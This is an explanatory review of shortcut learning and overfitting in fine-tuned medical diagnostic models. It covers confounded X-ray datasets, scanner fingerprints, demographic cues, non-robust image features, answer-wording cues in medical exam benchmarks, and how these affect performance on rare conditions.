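# Shortcut learning and overfitting in fine-tuned diagnostic AI, and the effect on rare conditions

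## How diagnostic models are fine-tuned, and what shortcuts and rarity mean

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's medical data, such as an X-ray, a heart tracing or a doctor's notes, and names the diseases or abnormal findings that the data suggest. Developers usually build it by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned from a very large body of images or text and training it further on medical examples with known answers. Two faults can arise during fine-tuning. In overfitting, the model fits the peculiarities of its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. In shortcut learning, it relies on a cue, such as the make of the scanner, that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Researchers often blame these faults when a fine-tuned model fails on uncommon diseases.

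### From base model to diagnostic model

Fine-tuning starts with a base model, a pretrained model that has had no further training on the medical task. Many recent base models are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. For example, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, fine-tuned MedGemma-4B to list the findings on a chest X-ray. MedGemma-4B is a small vision-language model whose pretraining included a good deal of biomedical data.

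The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers show the model an input and the answer it should give, then adjust the model's parameters to make that answer more probable. The answer may be one letter of a multiple-choice question, a list of labels, or a rationale (written reasoning that accompanies the diagnosis). Berger and colleagues used 2,000 X-rays with rationales written by a larger model, Gemini 2.5, which had been given the correct labels.

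A language model produces its answer in small pieces of text, or tokens. For an input *x* and a given answer made up of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, SFT minimises the negative log-probability of that answer:

Loss = −[log *p*(*t*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the input and the tokens before it. If the answer is a single letter, the loss has only one term. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11; at 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. Image classifiers that output a probability for each disease, rather than text, usually minimise a similar loss. In both cases the loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the labelled answer. If a tumour and a scanner mark predict that answer equally well, relying on either lowers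 the loss by the same amount.

Unlike SFT, which trains the model towards text that someone else supplied, reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards trains it towards its own better-scoring answers. The model produces several answers to the same question, a rule compares each with the answer key, and training makes those that score better more probable. In *MedVLM-R1*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had their model write six answers to each question about a scan. Each answer could earn one point for the right format and up to one for the right letter, and the algorithm (GRPO, the usual choice in this field) favoured those that scored above the rest of the group. But this kind of reward also depends on the final answer and not on the grounds for it, so a correct letter reached through an irrelevant cue earns full marks.

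### Overfitting and shortcuts

Developers commonly split their data at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest. This is an in-distribution test, because the test cases are new to the model but come from the same source as the training cases. It detects overfitting reasonably well, since a model that has only memorised its training cases will perform well on those and poorly on the held-out ones.

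The term "shortcut" in its present sense goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together problems that researchers had studied under names such as "dataset bias". The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but does not carry over to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. It classifies rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new cases from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only on an out-of-distribution test, in which the cases come from another hospital, device, task or range of diseases. The intended rule works on all three.

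Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy experiment in which they trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) all fitted the original pictures, so no test on pictures of that kind could have shown which of the three the network was using.

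Hospitals produce the same arrangement unintentionally. Sicker patients may go to one ward, and that ward may use its own scanner and settings. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, point out that a random split spreads such a link evenly across the training and test cases, so it helps the model on both. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times, fails to expose the shortcut for the same reason, so a high benchmark score does not rule one out. Across 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge notes, their models averaged 0.87 on held-out cases from the original source and 0.68 on cases from elsewhere, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

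Accuracy can also fall at a second hospital when a model has not learned a shortcut. The hospital may label its images differently, or its patients may differ in ways that make even a sound rule less accurate. For comparison, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model by SFT on 600 questions about MRI scans. Its accuracy on 300 unseen MRI questions rose from 61.67% to 94%. On scan types not included in the fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 50.67% to 54.33% for CT but dropped from 53% to 34% for X-rays. Pan and colleagues list overfitting among the faults of SFT, but a model that answers 94% of new MRI questions correctly has hardly overfitted in the strict sense. The drop on X-rays shows that the training did damage, but it does not identify a cue. To do that, researchers have to alter or remove the suspected cue and see whether the model's answers change.

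Whether a test counts as in-distribution or out-of-distribution is partly a matter of choice. Berger and colleagues trained on one collection of chest X-rays and tested on another, from Stanford, which uses the same 14 labels. They call the Stanford test in-distribution in some passages and out-of-distribution in others. Both descriptions are defensible because the hospital changed but the labelling scheme did not, so these terms alone are not a reliable basis for comparing studies.

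### Four meanings of "rare"

The European Union defines a rare disease as one that affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people. The United States, in its Orphan Drug Act of 1983, set the limit at fewer than 200,000 people in the country. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) counted 6,172 such diseases in Orphanet, a European reference database. They estimated that 3.5% to 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people, live with one at any time, excluding rare cancers and infections. The Pan American Health Organization more recently gave similar figures of "more than 7000" diseases and over 300 million people in *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes*, its account of the 2025 meeting that adopted a resolution on rare diseases.

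Patients are spread very unevenly across rare diseases. Of the diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues could analyse, 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million, while the 149 most common account for roughly four-fifths of all patients. A model that handled only those 149 well would serve most people with a rare disease but fail on nearly every rare disease.

In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,507 rare disease patients and close relatives in Europe and found that diagnosis took an average of 4.7 years from the first symptoms. The median was only about nine months, but a quarter of the patients waited five years or more, which raised the average. About 73% were misdiagnosed at least once. The survey did not include people who were still undiagnosed. The World Health Organization also names diagnostic delay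 as a frequent problem in its *Global action plan on rare diseases* (2026), which sets out the path to a ten-year plan due to go before member states in 2028.

Studies of AI often call a condition "rare" when the training set has few examples of it, whether or not it is rare in the population. Such conditions form the long tail of the data. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025), an account of a public competition in reading chest X-rays, cites an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, against the 45 labels in its own dataset. It describes 19 of those labels as new rare disease findings, including rib fracture, scoliosis and osteopenia (a mild loss of bone density), which any general hospital sees every week. Conversely, a disease that is rare in the population can be fairly well represented in the training data. *RareDxR1* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested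 a language model on 1,025 written cases of rare disease, and in 429 of them the disease had 19 or more cases in the training set.

A condition may also be absent from the training set altogether. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round of the competition, in which the organisers withheld the labels of six conditions, including goiter, scoliosis and osteopenia, from the training set and asked teams to recognise them. A base model's pretraining data may still have included these conditions.

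Finally, a patient may have an unusual form of a common disease, such as a melanoma with no dark pigment. A dataset can have thousands of examples labeled "melanoma" but only a handful of this form. This form is a hidden subgroup, meaning that it shares a label with the more common forms, so counting labels will not reveal the shortage.

Because of these distinctions, a model's success on an unlabelled goiter is little evidence of how it will perform on a metabolic disorder with 200 known patients worldwide. A model may also recognise that disorder from textbook knowledge and still miss an unpigmented melanoma.

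### How the scores treat uncommon conditions

For each case, a model typically produces a number for how likely each condition is. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition receives a higher number than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient for comparing hospitals because it needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no" and does not depend on how common the condition is. Lin and colleagues warn that this independence from how common a condition is can also make a model look better than it is on uncommon conditions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 X-rays show a condition, and 40 healthy images receive higher numbers than all ten. The AUROC is 0.96, but a doctor who wanted to catch all ten cases would have to check 50 images, 40 of them false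 alarms.

The F1 score looks at the decisions after a cut-off. It combines precision (the share of the model's alarms that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds), and equals twice the number of cases found, divided by that same number plus the false alarms and the missed cases. With several conditions there are two ways to summarise. Micro-F1 pools all decisions before it computes the score, so common conditions dominate. Macro-F1 computes a score for each condition and takes the plain average. An invented example with 1,000 X-rays:

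| Finding | Cases | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 400 | 360 | 40 | 40 | 0.90 |
| Bulla (air pocket in the lung) | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Goiter (enlarged thyroid) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All decisions pooled (micro-F1) | 420 | 361 | 59 | 40 | 0.88 |
| Average of the three scores (macro-F1) | | | | | 0.36 |

The model's micro-F1 is 0.88 even though it misses 19 of the 20 uncommon cases. Macro-F1 shows this failure, but it is sensitive to single cases. Finding one more bulla would raise macro-F1 by 0.05 and barely change micro-F1.

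The choice of score can decide which training method appears better. When Berger and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma-4B to give only labels, it reached a micro-F1 of 0.461 and a macro-F1 of 0.241. With short free-form reasoning before the labels, micro-F1 was lower (0.415) and macro-F1 slightly higher (0.253). They explain the reversal by saying that direct answering excels at common labels. That may be right, but a macro-F1 difference of 0.012 on 500 images is weak evidence for any claim about uncommon findings.

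AUROC and F1 can also rank models differently. In the competition that Dong and colleagues describe, the winning team had an AUROC of 0.926 and an average F1 of 0.352 on the 30 conditions with training labels. The third-placed team had a lower AUROC, 0.883, but a higher F1, 0.450. The organisers computed F1 at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for every condition, so a low F1 may reflect a poorly chosen cut-off rather than an inability to recognise the disease. On the six held-back conditions, the winner's F1 was 0.118, while three entries with near-chance AUROC scored 0.230.

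### One claim in three parts

Pan and colleagues make a common criticism, that supervision by final answers alone "often leads to overfitting, shortcut learning, and weaker performance" on out-of-distribution data, and they present reinforcement learning (RL) as a solution. People who extend this criticism to rare conditions combine three claims that can be true or false independently.

Researchers can test the claim that fine-tuning teaches shortcuts by checking whether the fine-tuned model depends more on an irrelevant cue than the base model does. A second claim is that shortcuts cause the failures on rare conditions. A model can rely on a scanner mark but miss a rare disease because it has never seen a case, so the test is whether performance on the rare condition recovers once the shortcut is removed. A third claim is that another kind of training would avoid both problems. A fair test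 of that claim keeps the base model and the data the same and changes only the training method.

Researchers also disagree about the cause of these problems, and four views recur. Some blame the datasets, whose images and exam questions contain cues that any capable learner would pick up. Others, including Pan and colleagues and Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025, *Med-R1*), blame the training objective, because it rewards the model for matching a given answer and not for reasoning towards it. A third group blames scarcity, since uncommon diseases have too few examples for a model to learn them, with or without shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues therefore set out to supply the missing knowledge. The fourth view is that narrow fine-tuning is itself the mistake, because a strong general model already knows something about many diseases that a small medical training set leaves out.

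## The case that medical image datasets teach the wrong cues

Some researchers blame the datasets when a model learns to recognize the scanner instead of the disease. They argue that the training loss rewards any cue that predicts the label, so if images of sick and healthy patients also differ in some irrelevant way, the data are confounded and any capable model will use the difference. On this view, the remedy lies less in the model than in how hospitals and researchers collect, process and label the images.

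### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Until 2018, developers mostly tested X-ray models on new images from the hospital that supplied the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, to detect pneumonia and eight other findings.

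A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when each set was tested alone. The combined score could exceed both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH. In the combined test, most pairs of one case with pneumonia and one without therefore match a Mount Sinai pneumonia case with a pneumonia-free NIH case, and a model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues ranked the cases by hospital alone and got an AUROC of 0.861.

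A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Using images from only one hospital would not have solved the problem. Another network told Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored one set of images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

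A model that can easily recognise the hospital might still not use it to predict pneumonia. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC in Indiana |
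|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the model did at the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The network, the loss and the number of images stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the correlation between hospital and pneumonia caused the model to rely on the hospital. The size of the harm is less certain, because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases. The harm also appeared smaller with the hospitals' natural data. Models trained on one hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, and the pooled model's score in Indiana (0.815) was, if anything, higher than theirs (0.725 and 0.756). Pooling greatly inflated the model's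 score at the training hospitals but did not clearly make it worse elsewhere.

Other cues enter the data through routine medical work. Dermatologists often ink the skin around a suspicious mole or lay a ruler beside it before photographing it, so ink and rulers can come to predict melanoma. Chest drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so a model can likewise learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse.

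### COVID-19 and near worst-case confounding

Each of Zech's hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia, though in different proportions. Many developers of the first COVID-19 models had no single source of patients both with and without the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) examined how those developers had assembled their training data.

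COVID-19 was new and images of it were scarce, so developers took positive cases from a public collection of journal figures and web images, and negative cases from an older hospital archive. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as cropping, lettering or the patient's posture, predicted the label almost perfectly. The real signs of COVID-19 predicted it less well, because some infected patients have X-rays with no visible trace of the disease. A model trained on such data therefore reaches a lower loss by learning to recognise the source than by learning to recognise the disease. Splitting the data randomly gives the test set the same flaw.

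DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding. Training the model to ignore where an image came from is a standard remedy, but it fails when source and diagnosis coincide, because the model also discards the information it needs to make the diagnosis.

To measure the effect, they rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 COVID-19 images and 112,120 NIH X-rays, and fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 on it. The model did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They then trained on the Spanish images instead, expecting fewer false cues because the positive and negative cases came from one region. That model also scored high on images from its own source and low on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections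 covered different periods.

The fall in accuracy could have other causes, and the group tested some of them. Simpler models showed the same fall. It also appeared when the positive test cases were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in what counted as "positive" is unlikely to explain it.

They also swapped the small markers that show left and right between two X-rays, one positive for COVID-19 and one negative. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. This shows that the markers can determine the model's answer, though one pair of images can't establish how often they do.

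DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at a second hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, did well at new hospitals too. If more men than women test positive in both places, a COVID-19 model that responds to sex gains accuracy in both. The patients' position in the frame also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in the two datasets. The group concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease, because half of that performance had vanished at the new hospitals and shared cues probably accounted for some of the rest. They did not measure the contribution of shared cues, so "a minority" is an inference. The same problem limits any estimate of accuracy elsewhere, including the one that Ong Ly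 and colleagues make without outside data, because even a correct estimate does not show whether the accuracy comes from signs of disease or from shortcuts.

Models trained on CT scans of COVID-19 had a similar problem. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset, and points to the same practice of taking positive and negative cases from separate places. That practice is even more likely with rare diseases than it was with COVID-19, because images of rare diseases tend to come from specialist centres and published case reports, while healthy images are easiest to get in bulk from a general hospital.

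### Predicting beer from a knee

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling, of the hospital group Dartmouth Health, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, a task with no medical basis. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) describes the experiment, which used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five sites in an arthritis study. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

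A knee doesn't show whether someone eats beans, so the networks must have used something correlated with eating them, such as the site or the equipment. The group had already found that a network could identify, with over 95% accuracy, the clinical centre where a knee X-ray was taken. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes differences between centres as a potential shortcut in predicting patient outcomes. Removing the cues helped little. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, when the researchers kept a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored, and networks could also detect the year of the X-ray.

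The experiment shows that an AUROC well above chance is not evidence that the image contains a sign of the thing predicted. The score for beer drinking is close to the 0.750 that Zech's NIH model achieved for pneumonia on NIH's own X-rays. The pneumonia model may still have learned signs of the disease, since pneumonia does show on an X-ray and a model can learn both these signs and shortcut cues. In the knee study, some of the signal may have come from the patients rather than the equipment, because age, sex and body weight affect both knees and drinking habits. That signal would be real information about the patient, though not about beer.

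### Age, sex and race as cues

Networks can estimate a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from an X-ray far better than radiologists can. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether diagnostic models use this information. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. Each model started as a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers then froze the trained models and tested how well their internal features predicted a patient's demographic group.

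Yang and colleagues could predict every attribute they tried from the models' features. The models also made more errors for some groups than for others. For an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. A model can contain information about age without using it, so the researchers compared many versions of each model. Among models trained to identify images with no findings, the versions whose features predicted age more accurately also had larger gaps in error rates between age groups (a correlation of 0.82). This fits the idea that the models used age as a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence than Zech's experiments with altered training sets, because the researchers did not test whether changing a patient's apparent age changed the diagnosis.

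Correction worked well on the Boston data. One method gives more weight in training to the group on which the model does worst. Another, called DANN, trains the features so that a second network cannot predict the patient's group from them. Both could close the gap for an enlarged heart while keeping a similar AUROC. However, the fairer models for "no finding" gave probabilities whose reliability differed more between groups.

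The corrected models did not reliably stay fair at other hospitals. Models with better overall accuracy in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere. But in five of 16 combinations of finding and demographic attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. One reason is that a change of hospital can affect groups unequally. In an example from the earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), a model trained at Stanford wrongly declared ill men and ill women healthy at almost equal rates. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

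Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, finding and attribute, the models whose features held the least demographic information tended to be the fairest, which supports removing demographic cues. DANN did best of the methods compared. But it would be a mistake to choose a model because its error rates look equal at the hospital that trained it.

### When the cue is evidence

Doctors use age, sex and setting all the time, and rightly. Breast cancer is far more common in women, and a shadow on the lung means something different in an intensive care patient than in a healthy student. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

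odds of disease after the image = odds before the image × strength of the image evidence

Suppose a shadow is five times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, the shadow raises the probability of pneumonia to 72%. At the NIH, where the rate was 1.2%, it raises the probability to only 6%. A model that ignored the hospital would give both patients the same probability and be wrong about at least one of them. By this reasoning, some of what Zech and colleagues describe looks like sound use of background rates.

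The defence depends on whether the background rate is real and whether it holds where people use the model. Part of the Mount Sinai figure came from its labelling software, which counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sources were stricter. A model that learns this difference learns nothing about patients. Even a real rate can be useless at a third hospital, as the Indiana results show.

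Yang and colleagues accept that sex can be a direct cause of some diseases, and in the 2023 version they argue that a model should then rely on it only to the extent of its true effect. Race is a harder case because it may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and that connection varies between places and over time. They leave the decision to those who deploy the model.

Cues that do predict disease can also cause a practical problem. A doctor who asks for a reading of an X-ray already knows the patient's age and ward. If these have also influenced the model's output without the doctor realizing, the doctor will count them twice when combining that output with the rest of the case. Zech and colleagues add that a model that rates pneumonia as more likely because the X-ray came from a portable scanner might work at many hospitals and still be of little clinical use. The doctor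 can infer from the portable scanner only that someone thought the patient was too ill to move.

A demographic cue such as age is evidence rather than a shortcut if its link with the disease is real and stable and the model gives it the right weight. A left-right marker is never evidence of disease. The ward is an intermediate case, because it can help predict disease but the link may change between hospitals. Entering the ward or the local disease rate as an explicit input is therefore safer than letting the model infer it from the image, since staff can correct the input when the model moves to another hospital.

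### Scanner fingerprints and invisible patterns

Choosing similar equipment carefully may not be enough to keep device-specific cues out of a dataset. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, in which laser pulses make tissue emit ultrasound. They found that four devices of the same model each left different traces, caused by factors such as broken sensors and differences in laser energy. Their tests on people used images from two of the devices, covering 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with narrowed leg arteries. Even after the researchers corrected the visible artefacts, a network could identify perfectly which of the two devices had produced an image (AUROC 1.0). It still scored 0.98 on patches three millimetres wide, about 1% of the image.

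Bender and colleagues then varied the link between device and disease in the training data, from 0 (no link) to 1 (one device for the sick, the other for the healthy). At 1, the disease model relied completely on the device. Bias was already visible at 0.25, where one device imaged 62.5% of the sick and 37.5% of the healthy, given equal numbers of sick and healthy people and equal use of both devices. A study with several centres could easily produce that imbalance by accident. When the training data had no link, the model performed steadily whatever the mix in the test set.

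This repeats Zech's result in a new kind of imaging and helps explain why even weak links between device and disease matter. Recognising the device was trivial, while recognising the disease was hard (AUROC about 0.77), so the model tended to use the device as a cue even when it was not fully reliable. However, the two devices were slightly different versions of the same device model, and truly identical machines might be harder to tell apart. The same group had earlier found a sex shortcut in this kind of imaging (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*). In the newer data, the images depended more on the device than on the patient's sex.

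Unlike the cues above, which can be named even if people cannot see them, the cues that Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* have no name of their own. They studied non-robust features, which are patterns that look like noise to people but help a network predict the right class. A tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can switch such a pattern to one that indicates another class.

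The researchers isolated such patterns by an ingenious route:

1. They trained a network on medical images in the usual way.
2. For each training image that it classified correctly, they picked another class at random and altered the pixels until the network chose that class. No pixel changed by more than 4/255 of the brightness range, so a specialist would have noticed nothing.
3. They labelled the altered image with the new class. To a specialist, the collection would now look like ordinary images with random wrong labels.
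4. They trained a second network on this collection and tested it on untouched images with the correct labels.

The visible anatomy no longer matched the labels, so the second network could have learned anything useful only from the hidden patterns. It reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. It beat chance on all five tasks, which came from MedMNIST, a benchmark collection of small medical images.

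Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to resist such pixel changes, which discourages them from using the hidden patterns. Accuracy on retinal scans fell from 82.9% to 72.6%. But when the researchers blurred the scans, added noise or otherwise degraded them, the resistant network averaged 60.9% and the ordinary one 27.7%. Resistant networks did better on degraded images in four of the five tasks, all except pneumonia.

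These results only partly support the view that datasets are at fault. They support its premise that a network will use whatever predicts the label. But they also suggest that some fragile cues do not come from an avoidable mistake in collection, and that a hospital which dropped them would lose accuracy on its own patients. The experiment is limited because the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, the damage was artificial, and nobody knows what the hidden patterns correspond to. Some might be fragile but real traces of disease, and others might be traces of a scanner.

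### Whether fine-tuning is to blame

Zech, DeGrave, Yang and their colleagues all fine-tuned networks pretrained on everyday photographs. These networks could not diagnose anything before fine-tuning, so the studies cannot show whether fine-tuning worsens an existing diagnostic ability. Training on confounded images is enough to teach a network fragile cues, even without pretraining. Mouton and colleagues used no pretrained weights, and their networks still learned such cues. DeGrave's group also trained a smaller network from random starting weights and found the same gap between hospitals.

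Fine-tuning may still add to the problem in two ways. Zech and colleagues point out that developers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels to suit networks pretrained on photographs. This can erase small signs of disease and leave the model more dependent on confounders, although they did not test the idea. Base models already trained on medical images raise a second concern. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, warns that a cue in such a model's pretrained features can spread to many later tasks. A developer could then fine-tune on a well-balanced set of images but still start from a model that recognises which hospital an image came from.

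## The case that exam-style questions reward answering without diagnosing

The criticism of the datasets also applies to language models and vision-language models, which often learn from exam questions instead of labelled scans. A multiple-choice question lists the correct answer among several wrong ones, and the wording may reveal the correct one, much as a scanner mark can reveal the label of an X-ray.

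The best-known source of exam-style questions is MedQA, a collection of questions for the US medical licensing exam. It has 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. Developers of medical models commonly fine-tune on the training questions. All three sets come from the same kind of exam, so test scores can't reveal whether a model relies on a recurring quirk of wording. Scores are now close to 100%. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) found that the best general model they tried answered 96.86% of the test questions correctly.

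Critics of these benchmarks claim that the questions permit shortcuts and that fine-tuning teaches models to use them. A benchmark permits a shortcut if a model can beat chance without the evidence that the question is meant to test, which researchers can show by withholding that evidence. Showing that fine-tuning teaches the shortcut requires comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. Most of the published work is about the first claim.

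### Answers without the image or the question

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined 7,706 questions with images from six collections: the picture quizzes of the medical journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, questions from the study platform AMBOSS, and the research benchmarks MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and the health and medicine part of MMMU. They ran partial-input tests, which withhold part of the question, on 13 configurations of open models from the Qwen and MedGemma families. Guessing would score about 22%. The last column of the table covers a filtered set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM.

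| What the model receives | Accuracy, all six collections | Accuracy, MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

On the full collections, adding the image raised the models' text-only scores by fewer than nine points, so the full score is a poor measure of how well a model interprets images. The models may still have been diagnosing, because the question text contains the patient's history, symptoms and test results, and doctors make many diagnoses from those alone.

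Only the options-only test removes all information about the patient, and the models scored less than eight points above chance on it. Some of that margin may come from medical knowledge, since some diagnoses are more likely to be correct than others, regardless of the patient.

### Removing one cue at a time

Wang and colleagues edited the answer options and compared accuracy before and after the edits to find out which features of the wording matter. They chose cues that guides for exam writers have warned about for decades. The correct option may be the longest, or the wrong options may contain absolute words such as "always" or "only", which lead experienced test-takers to reject them. In some questions, only the correct option includes a location, direction or procedure target.

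A language model, GPT-5.4, proposed small edits to the questions that kept the same option correct. To remove length as a cue, it expanded one or two wrong options until the correct one no longer stood out. Each of 17 model configurations then answered both the original and edited versions 20 times.

| Cue removed | Pairs of questions | Average change in accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
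| Correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points | −1.8 to −10.7 |
| Absolute wording in wrong options | 101 | −3.50 points | −1.0 to −7.1 |
| Spatial or similar phrasing only in the correct option | 101 | −4.77 points | −0.1 to −8.1 |

An edit can also make a question harder by making a wrong option more believable, so Wang and colleagues checked which options models switched to. After the length edits, models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. In a reverse test that showed only the options, shortening the correct one made models choose it 6.79 points less often. The rate barely changed in 21 questions where this step left the text unchanged. Medical reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. These results are good evidence that models use length to choose answers,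 although Wang and colleagues accept that changes in plausibility may still contribute.

The effect on the benchmark score is probably small, however. The correct option was the single longest in 1,664 questions, about a fifth of the total. If accuracy on all of these questions fell by 6.58 points after editing, the overall score would fall by only about 1.4 points. The cue was also concentrated in two collections. The correct option was the single longest in 38.5% of MedThinkVQA questions and 32.1% of *JAMA* questions, where chance would give at most 20% and 25%. In the other four collections, the rate was close to or below chance. GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring model in the tests, lost 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

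Other cues are in the image. One question that the researchers repaired describes a 14-year-old girl with 24 hours of pain in the lower left abdomen and a normal urine test. The correct option is isolated torsion (twisting) of the left fallopian tube, and the others are epiploic appendagitis, acute appendicitis "(for right-sided disease)", tubo-ovarian torsion and colitis. The image carried the printed label "Left fallopian tube".

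The repair erased the label. An automated check found that the leak was gone but flagged that the edit had also removed arrows showing where to look. The paper doesn't report how any model answered the repaired version. On the original, a model that saw only the image and options mentioned the labels but still chose the wrong answer. The repaired version still has a cue in its text, because the girl's pain is on the left and only the correct option contains the word "left".

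A shortcut can also raise a model's score on a rare disease. Another question asks which of five X-rays best shows a genetic disorder of collagen, in effect osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease). The correct X-ray shows a metal rod that surgeons put into the bone. A Qwen model chose the wrong X-ray when it saw the whole question, but when the researchers withheld the question, it chose the correct one and mentioned the rod. This is a single case, but it shows why a correct answer about a rare disease is weak evidence that a model recognises the disease.

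### The filtered set of 1,000 questions

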